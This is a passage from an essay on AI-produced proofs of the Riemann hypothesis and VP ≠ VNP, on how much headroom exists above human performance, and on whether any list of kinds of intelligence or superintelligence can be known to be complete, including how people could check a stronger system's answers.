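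The proof came from an expert, a model, a competitor's published work and a library of checked mathematics that volunteers built over many years. A defender of the degree view can describe this combination as a small organisation with an extremely capable new member.

Others can answer that mathematicians had tried for 167 years and no organisation of people had succeeded, though this doesn't show that people could never have done it. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. If a proof would have come by then without AI, AI brought it forward by a decade or two, but the forecasters may have been counting on AI to find it.

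On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. Readers using AI models found problems in the 940-page draft within hours, and according to Mowshowitz, Masullo says it is far from ready. If someone repairs it, the Riemann hypothesis will no longer be a candidate for something only AI could prove.

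#### Whether people can follow it

At first hardly anyone could explain the proof. Maier wrote three days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's description "reads like it was written by an insane person". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

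The proof's length made it seem harder for people to understand than it was. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke and said the real figure was about 60,000. He also suspected that most of it was unnecessary. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a Lean version of 76,000 lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need about 23 years for the first version and just over five weeks for the second. Reading a line doesn't mean understanding it, but a specialist can at least attempt the shorter version.

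Explanations of the proof also appeared quickly, and people are using AI to learn to follow it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and finds that the main difficulty lies in one estimate. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide, with help from three AI systems within two days of the release. The guide still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

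Mathematicians have had to digest each other's proofs before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap in it, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. His proof is a good example of Tao's remark, quoted by McBurnett, that a theorem should eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof".

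De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight to count as a proof. By that definition, an AI result that was permanently beyond human understanding wouldn't be a proof. This settles what to call such a result, but not whether an AI could understand something in it that people can't.

For now, the Riemann proof supports at most a practical difference in kind, and perhaps only a temporary one. It doesn't support a difference in principle, since each step follows rules that a person could apply. The best evidence for a lasting difference would be a short proof that specialists still could not understand after years of work.

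### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed it in the late 1970s, and it concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently.

The standard example uses a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With n rows, both add up n! products, but half of the determinant's products have a minus sign. Because of these minus signs, a computer can simplify the grid row by row and find the determinant in about n³ steps. The best known general method for the permanent takes about n × 2^n steps. With 50 rows, that is 125,000 steps for the determinant and 5.6 × 10^16 for the permanent.

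The new proofs show that rearranging the calculation cannot close this gap. If a method uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps it needs for the permanent must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the theory of computation, called this the year's most important result in that field, "for now".

People posed the problem and developed the theory around it over more than four decades, and AI wrote the proofs. This supports a difference in kind in practice if people would never have found a proof without AI. A sceptic can reply that they might only have needed more time. Two companies had proofs ready at almost the same time, which also suggests that the problem had come within reach of AI generally, without any one model making a unique leap.

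The theorem applies to AI as much as to people. There is no efficient method for computing the permanent that uses only those two operations, so even a superintelligence with a computer the size of a planet couldn't find one.

### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. An AI can't exceed people by more than the headroom, however intelligent it is. Grace guesses that the areas that matter most have a lot of headroom, but says this is an open question.

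Some tasks leave little room for improvement because people already do them almost perfectly. A machine can solve a Rubik's cube faster than a person, but not much more reliably. Other tasks leave little room because people already get most of the possible value from them. Grace suggests that forks may be 95% as good as they can be, in which case even a perfect designer could improve them by only about 5%.

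Difficult tasks can also leave little room for improvement. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only 20 days. In reality, errors in the smallest movements of the air grow faster than that, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. An AI might reach that limit sooner or more cheaply than people do, but it could not go far beyond it.

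Machines have much more room to improve on people where people use slow or clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, one could have guessed that a machine would be far better at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind and the task doesn't require that limit. A faster mind could also do much better at tasks that depend mainly on thinking time. It would gain less in medical research, because researchers have to wait for trial results.

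It is possible to play chess far better than the best humans, though nobody in 1990 could have known how much better. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a gap of 700 rating points would mean that the weaker player scores less than 2% of the available game points.

In a contest, being better than an opponent may matter even when better performance brings no overall gain. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with much the same verdicts as before. An AI in such a system could have a decisive advantage over a human lawyer, but would lose it once the other side used AI too.

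Headroom also depends on whom the AI is compared with. An engineer working alone has far more room for improvement than Boeing, whose thousands of specialists have already found many of the ways to make an airliner better. If the best possible airliner used only 20% less fuel than Boeing's, no AI could beat the company by more than that, although it might produce the design in a month. On tasks like this, the AI's work would be better than the company's only in degree, and any difference in kind would have to come from speed.

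Once someone has found a correct proof, no other proof can be more correct. The only ways left to do better are to find proofs sooner and to make them easier to understand. An AI could be far better than people at finding proofs quickly but still worse at making them understandable.

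## Whether a list of the kinds of intelligence can be known to be complete

Bostrom divided superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms, but he didn't argue that these were the only ones. In the 2014 reading group on his book, Grace asked whether he had missed any, and commenters on *Superintelligence 5* suggested several. One participant proposed sensing, because telescopes, microscopes and gene sequencers were improving so fast, and the handling of physical objects, which future robots would need. This participant also thought wisdom might be relevant. Another wished that Bostrom had added conscious AI as a fourth form, so that readers could compare its direct reach with that of the other three.

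### What counts as a form

Whether these belong on the list depends on what it is a list of. Grace takes it as a list of ways intelligence can be better, just as a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A participant objected that "collective" describes how a system works inside, not a way of being better, and suggested "highly parallel" instead.

On this reading, the list is complete only because quality covers everything the other two leave out. One participant called it a "grab-bag" for improvements that people don't usually measure in any simple way. Every animal fits into a list of cats, dogs and others, but nobody can learn from that list what the others are. Similarly, a mind with a sense for programs would count as a quality superintelligence, although nobody could have predicted such a sense from the list of kinds of intelligence.

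A list of the kinds of intelligence has no obvious end if it is a list of abilities. Better sensors alone are not a form of intelligence, since a better telescope gives an astronomer more information without making the astronomer cleverer. But interpreting a new kind of signal may require a new ability, as when a bat's brain locates a moth from tiny differences between echoes. Handling objects likewise takes both a body and the ability to plan and control its movements. Wisdom is partly skill at judging how to reach a goal, which most definitions of intelligence include, and partly skill at choosing good goals, which many leave out. Consciousness would be an extra form only if conscious systems could do something that other systems couldn't, or do it better, and nobody knows whether they could.

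### Whether a missing form would matter

Leaving a form of intelligence off the list might be harmless if any system could eventually build whatever form it lacked. Bostrom argues that each of the three forms he describes could eventually build the others, but his argument covers only those three, and nobody can set out to build a form that nobody has thought of.

People couldn't aim for an unknown form of intelligence, but they might create one by accident. Evolution produced human minds without a plan, and engineers train neural networks without knowing in advance everything the networks will be able to do.

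Even then, equal indirect reach makes an omission harmless only for tasks that can wait. Suppose that a system of the unknown form could design a vaccine in a week, and that people would need 30 years to build such a system. Their ability to build it eventually would not help in an epidemic that lasts two years.

### Deriving the list from a definition

One way to be sure of leaving nothing out is to define intelligence so broadly that the definition covers every possible ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with the formula

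Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set called E. The terms are as follows.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
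- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for more. Some such rule is necessary because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight.

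Almost any game or problem fits this scheme. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one is right half the time, which is the best anyone can do. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter write that a well-defined measure of intelligence broader than theirs would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, because it would have to include a problem that no computer could pose. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, "some of which humans may not have", and avoid listing those abilities. An ability that nobody has thought of would raise an agent's score if it helped in any of the environments in the measure.

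But the result is a single number, so every difference between two agents becomes a difference in degree. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a K of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and the other with a K of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Agent A earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and can never earn anything in the other. Agent B earns 0.2 in the simpler one and the full 1 in the other. A's score is 0.8/8, or 0.1, and B's is 0.2/8 + 1/32, or about 0.056. A scores higher even though B can do something A can't do at all, and nobody could tell from the two scores that B has this ability and A lacks it.

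Keeping the result for each environment separate instead of adding them up would preserve the difference, but it would give an infinitely long list of tasks with no grouping into kinds. The definition covers every computable task, but that does not mean anyone knows what kinds of ability those tasks require.

The weights are another problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments with a K of 100 bits or less. A single environment with a K of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^−301, so an ability useful only there would make no noticeable difference to the score.

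The score also depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable rule for choosing actions can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even the rule of always doing the same thing. Such a machine gives a great deal of weight to one environment, where an agent can earn rewards as long as it follows the chosen rule but gets none after breaking it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise notes that, with the right machine, performance in a single environment can determine an agent's score almost exactly.

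Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect how agents compare. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, but they had no elegant way to choose the right one. Their claim to cover everything also depends on current physics. If physicists discovered a process that no computer could simulate, Legg and Hutter think it might be possible to base a new definition on it.

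The definition addresses some of the reading group's suggestions. Legg and Hutter count consciousness only to the extent that it measurably affects performance, and they would say the same of creativity or emotion. That is a reasonable choice for engineers who want to build capable machines, but it only settles what "intelligence" will mean and leaves open whether conscious systems have an ability that others lack.

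### Finding abilities in test results

Psychologists have tried to discover the kinds of human intelligence from data. They give many different tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. Suppose scores on a vocabulary test correlate at 0.8 with some underlying verbal ability, and scores on a reading test correlate at 0.7 with it. If the tests have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Factor analysis uses the correlations between tests to infer a small set of underlying abilities that could explain them.

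The best-known result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has three levels. The top level is a general ability that contributes to performance on all the tests. The middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory, and the bottom level contains more than 80 narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the model, including smell and touch.

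Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten areas of cognition on this model, leaving out six physical or sensory abilities. They made other changes too, such as separating the storage of long-term memories from their retrieval, which McGrew treats as one ability. They state that their conception of intelligence is "not exhaustive" and give control of one's own body as an example of something they omitted.

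Aguilera Briones points out an advantage of using an existing psychological model. Psychologists fixed its structure beforehand, so nobody can quietly shorten the list after seeing which tests an AI fails. This protects against cheating, but it doesn't show that the list was complete to begin with.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average over the ten areas can hide that an ability is completely absent. An ability that is not on the list is even easier to miss. GPT-5 scored 57 points out of 100, with a zero for storing new memories. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left that area out, the model would have scored 57 out of 90, or 63%, with no zeros.

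Psychologists also disagree about how many abilities people have, and *Universal Intelligence* describes some of the alternatives. Charles Spearman emphasised one general ability, Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary ones, and J. P. Guilford proposed 120 categories and later 150. Howard Gardner's list also has seven entries, but they include musical ability and skill in understanding other people. Some of this disagreement is about how finely to divide the same abilities, so a longer list isn't necessarily more complete.

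None of these lists could include an ability that every person lacks, because factor analysis relies on differences between people. European robins, for example, can sense the direction of the earth's magnetic field. If psychologists asked 1,000 people to point north in a sealed room, the people would presumably just guess. Their scores would depend on luck and would not correlate with their scores on anything else, so the analysis would not reveal a new ability. It would also miss an ability that everyone had to exactly the same extent. A new factor might appear if the psychologists could test robins and people together, but they would first have to think of the test.

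Researchers could run the same analysis on AI systems. That might reveal abilities that people don't have, and it would avoid assuming that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. But it could only reveal abilities that affected performance on the chosen tests.

### Listing what people can imagine

The remaining method is to list kinds of intelligence until no more come to mind. Its weakness is that people can't perceive their own blind spots, as Goldfeder and colleagues say.

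In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford described a similar weakness in science, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This works only if they have considered all the serious ones, and Stanford argues that they often haven't.

In 1850, for example, Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The particle theory of the time predicted the opposite, so many physicists took the result as proof that light was a wave. The physicist Pierre Duhem later asked how they knew there were only two possibilities. In quantum theory, light behaves like a wave in some experiments and like particles in others, which neither side in 1850 had imagined.

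*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main examples, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause their children's features. He didn't consider that both might come from the same hereditary material, which the parents pass on. August Weismann didn't think of a way for different types of cell to contain full copies of the same hereditary information. Stanford can be confident that these were serious alternatives because later biologists accepted them.

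Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that these are mostly failures of individuals. Other scientists thought of the missing ideas fairly soon, and a much larger scientific community with more time should do even better. Stanford answers that the range of serious theories may have no limit, in which case no community would ever consider them all.

Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford hasn't shown this. People who are bad at noticing tigers will miss some, but it doesn't follow that there is always another tiger. Ruhmkorff also thinks the historical sample is biased. Nobody can name an unconceived alternative to a theory that scientists still accept, so the sample includes only theories they have since replaced. It could never include a case in which scientists had thought of every alternative.

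This objection also applies to lists of intelligences. We remember the lists that turned out to be too short, and we can't identify the ones that were complete. Past omissions are a reason for caution, but they don't show that there is always another kind to find.

Chakravartty (2008) suggests that a more selective belief in science can escape the problem, for example by trusting the best-supported parts of a theory and staying undecided about the rest. Someone could similarly trust the entries on Bostrom's list without assuming that there are no others, since thinking faster, for instance, is an advantage whether or not there is a fourth form.

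Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance that a theory has unknown rivals depends partly on how scientists organise their community and how much time has passed. Failing to find something is better evidence that it doesn't exist when many people have looked hard for it. Bostrom's list has little support by this standard, because it is only twelve years old and few people have spent much time trying to add to it. A physicist has far more to gain from finding a rival to general relativity than anyone has from finding a fourth form of superintelligence.

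### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose that researchers draw 100 tasks at random from a large pool and work out which kind of ability explains an AI's success at each. Speed explains 60 of them, parallel work 25 and better algorithms 12. The other three tasks each depend on a different kind of ability that appears nowhere else in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task will show a new kind is

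(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tasks) = 3/100 = 3%.

To see why, we can set each task aside in turn and check whether the other 99 include its kind. They do in 97 cases. In the other three, the task would have been of a new kind if it had come last.

With only three such kinds, the estimate is rough. It also doesn't measure how many kinds are missing. There might be one unknown kind that 3% of tasks require, or 3,000 that each turn up once in 100,000 tasks.

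More seriously, the calculation assumes a random sample. An entomologist who counts moths at a lamp can use the calculation to estimate the chance that the next moth there will belong to a new species. But some moths fly only by day, and no number of nights at the lamp will reveal them. Likewise, when people write the tasks, the sample will not reveal a kind of ability that matters only in tasks they would never think of.

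Suppose that one useful task in ten depends on a kind of intelligence for which nobody can think of a test. A million tasks written by people would include none of those tasks. Every familiar kind would probably have turned up many times, so the estimated share of tasks that depend on an unseen kind would be close to zero, although the true share would still be 10%. People also have to label the results, and researchers who file every puzzling success under "quality" will never record a new kind, whichever tasks they use.

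Computers could choose the tasks instead. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents in environments produced by randomly generated programs. The Good–Turing estimate would then be valid for the next environment generated the same way, as long as the researchers labelled the results correctly. But if simple environments were the most common, as they are under Legg and Hutter's weights, researchers might learn little about science or engineering from the results. Choosing harder environments by hand would bring back the original problem.

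### Lists that mathematicians have proved complete

In mathematics, people sometimes know that a list is complete without having to search for more items. For example, there can be only five solids without dents whose faces are identical regular polygons, with the same number of faces at every corner. At least three faces have to meet at a corner, and their angles there have to add up to less than 360 degrees, because otherwise the faces would lie flat or not fit. This leaves only five possibilities for each corner: three, four or five triangles, three squares, or three pentagons.

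The list of finite simple groups was much harder to complete. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a square. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are of whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that each finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, called the Monster, contains about 8 × 10^53 operations.

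The history of this list shows that a long search with no new finds can be misleading. Émile Mathieu found five of the exceptions between 1861 and 1873, and nobody found another for about 90 years. Zvonimir Janko discovered a sixth in 1965, and within roughly a decade mathematicians had evidence for the other 20. The proof that there are no more runs to over 10,000 pages, and around a hundred people contributed to it. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but it had a gap that others did not fill until 2004.

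Mathematicians could prove that their list of finite simple groups was complete because "finite simple group" has an exact definition. They could take any group that met the definition, assume nothing else about it, and show that it had to be on the list. Nobody has defined "kind of intelligence" precisely enough for such an argument. If somebody did, a proof might follow, but others could still ask whether the definition left out something important.

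### Seeing the effects of an unknown ability

People can have evidence of an ability before they know what it is. In the 1790s the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly without hitting obstacles. The Swiss surgeon Louis Jurine found that bats with blocked ears could not. This was puzzling because bats seemed to fly in silence. In 1938 Donald Griffin and George Pierce used a detector of very high-pitched sound to pick up the bats' calls, and experiments soon showed that bats navigate by the echoes.

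A success that no known ability could explain would be a similar sign in an AI. People would have to recognise the success, but they often could, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose someone wants to find the two prime numbers whose product is 829,348,951. Trying the primes in order takes a thousand divisions, since the smaller of the two is the thousandth prime, 7,919. Anyone who has the answer, 7,919 × 104,729, can check it with one multiplication.

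Formal proofs let people check mathematical arguments in a similar way. Each very small step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a fairly simple program can check them all. Nobody has to understand the idea behind the proof, which is how the Lean community could certify the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it from beginning to end. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

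Some answers have no known proof that is short enough to check. A questioner may still be able to test them through an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

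The same approach works for some extremely long calculations. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for the permanent, the quantity in the VP ≠ VNP problem, so the questioner can check its value without calculating it. A solver who gives a false value for a large grid has to support it with a false formula about smaller grids, and the questioner tests that formula at a random point. The false formula and the correct one are different polynomials, so if their degree is at most d, they agree at no more than d points. If there are billions of points, the solver will almost certainly have to give another false value for a smaller grid. Eventually the grid contains a single number, and the questioner can see that the solver's value is wrong.

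Adi Shamir soon extended this result to every problem that a computer can solve using memory of at most some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A person with an ordinary computer could therefore, in principle, check a far more powerful system's answers to many questions that the person could never have solved, as long as the system could also answer the follow-up questions.

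### What a successful check leaves unknown

The colour-blind man learns that his friend can tell the balls apart, but not how. She may be looking at the colours, or she may have noticed a scratch on one ball. Even if he rules out scratches, he won't know what red looks like.

A correct answer from an AI also has several possible explanations. If a system finds the prime factors of an enormous number, it may have a new method, or it may have run a familiar one on a very fast computer. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by limiting the system's computing resources. If the best known method would take a year on a certain computer and the system needs only a minute on the same machine, the computer's speed doesn't explain the result. Researchers can also pick new numbers at random, so the system can't have stored the answers beforehand.

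Researchers might conclude that the system has a better algorithm, but people may be able to learn and use that algorithm too. To show that the system has an ability people could never acquire, researchers would have to rule out every other explanation. They would then face Stanford's problem again, because the right explanation may be one they haven't considered. Examining the system's internals could help, as it did with AlphaZero's chess concepts, but only if they recognised what they found.

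Legg and Hutter define intelligence by how well a system performs across all environments, regardless of how it does so. A machine that performed well enough would be intelligent even if it only looked up its answers in an impossibly large table. That makes sense for a measure of performance, but it doesn't help us decide whether two systems with the same results have different kinds of intelligence.

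Some answers are also hard to check. If an AI claimed that a particular constitution would make people happiest over the next 200 years, nobody alive today could find out whether it was right. Short-term predictions are easier to check, because people can wait and see. A system that regularly predicted the day and place of large earthquakes would clearly be doing something people can't do now, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. But its success might come from better data, and seismologists with the same data might learn to predict earthquakes equally well.

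If people could trace even one success to a kind of ability that isn't on a list, that would prove the list incomplete. But no number of tests can prove a list complete, because tests would miss any ability that doesn't affect their results.
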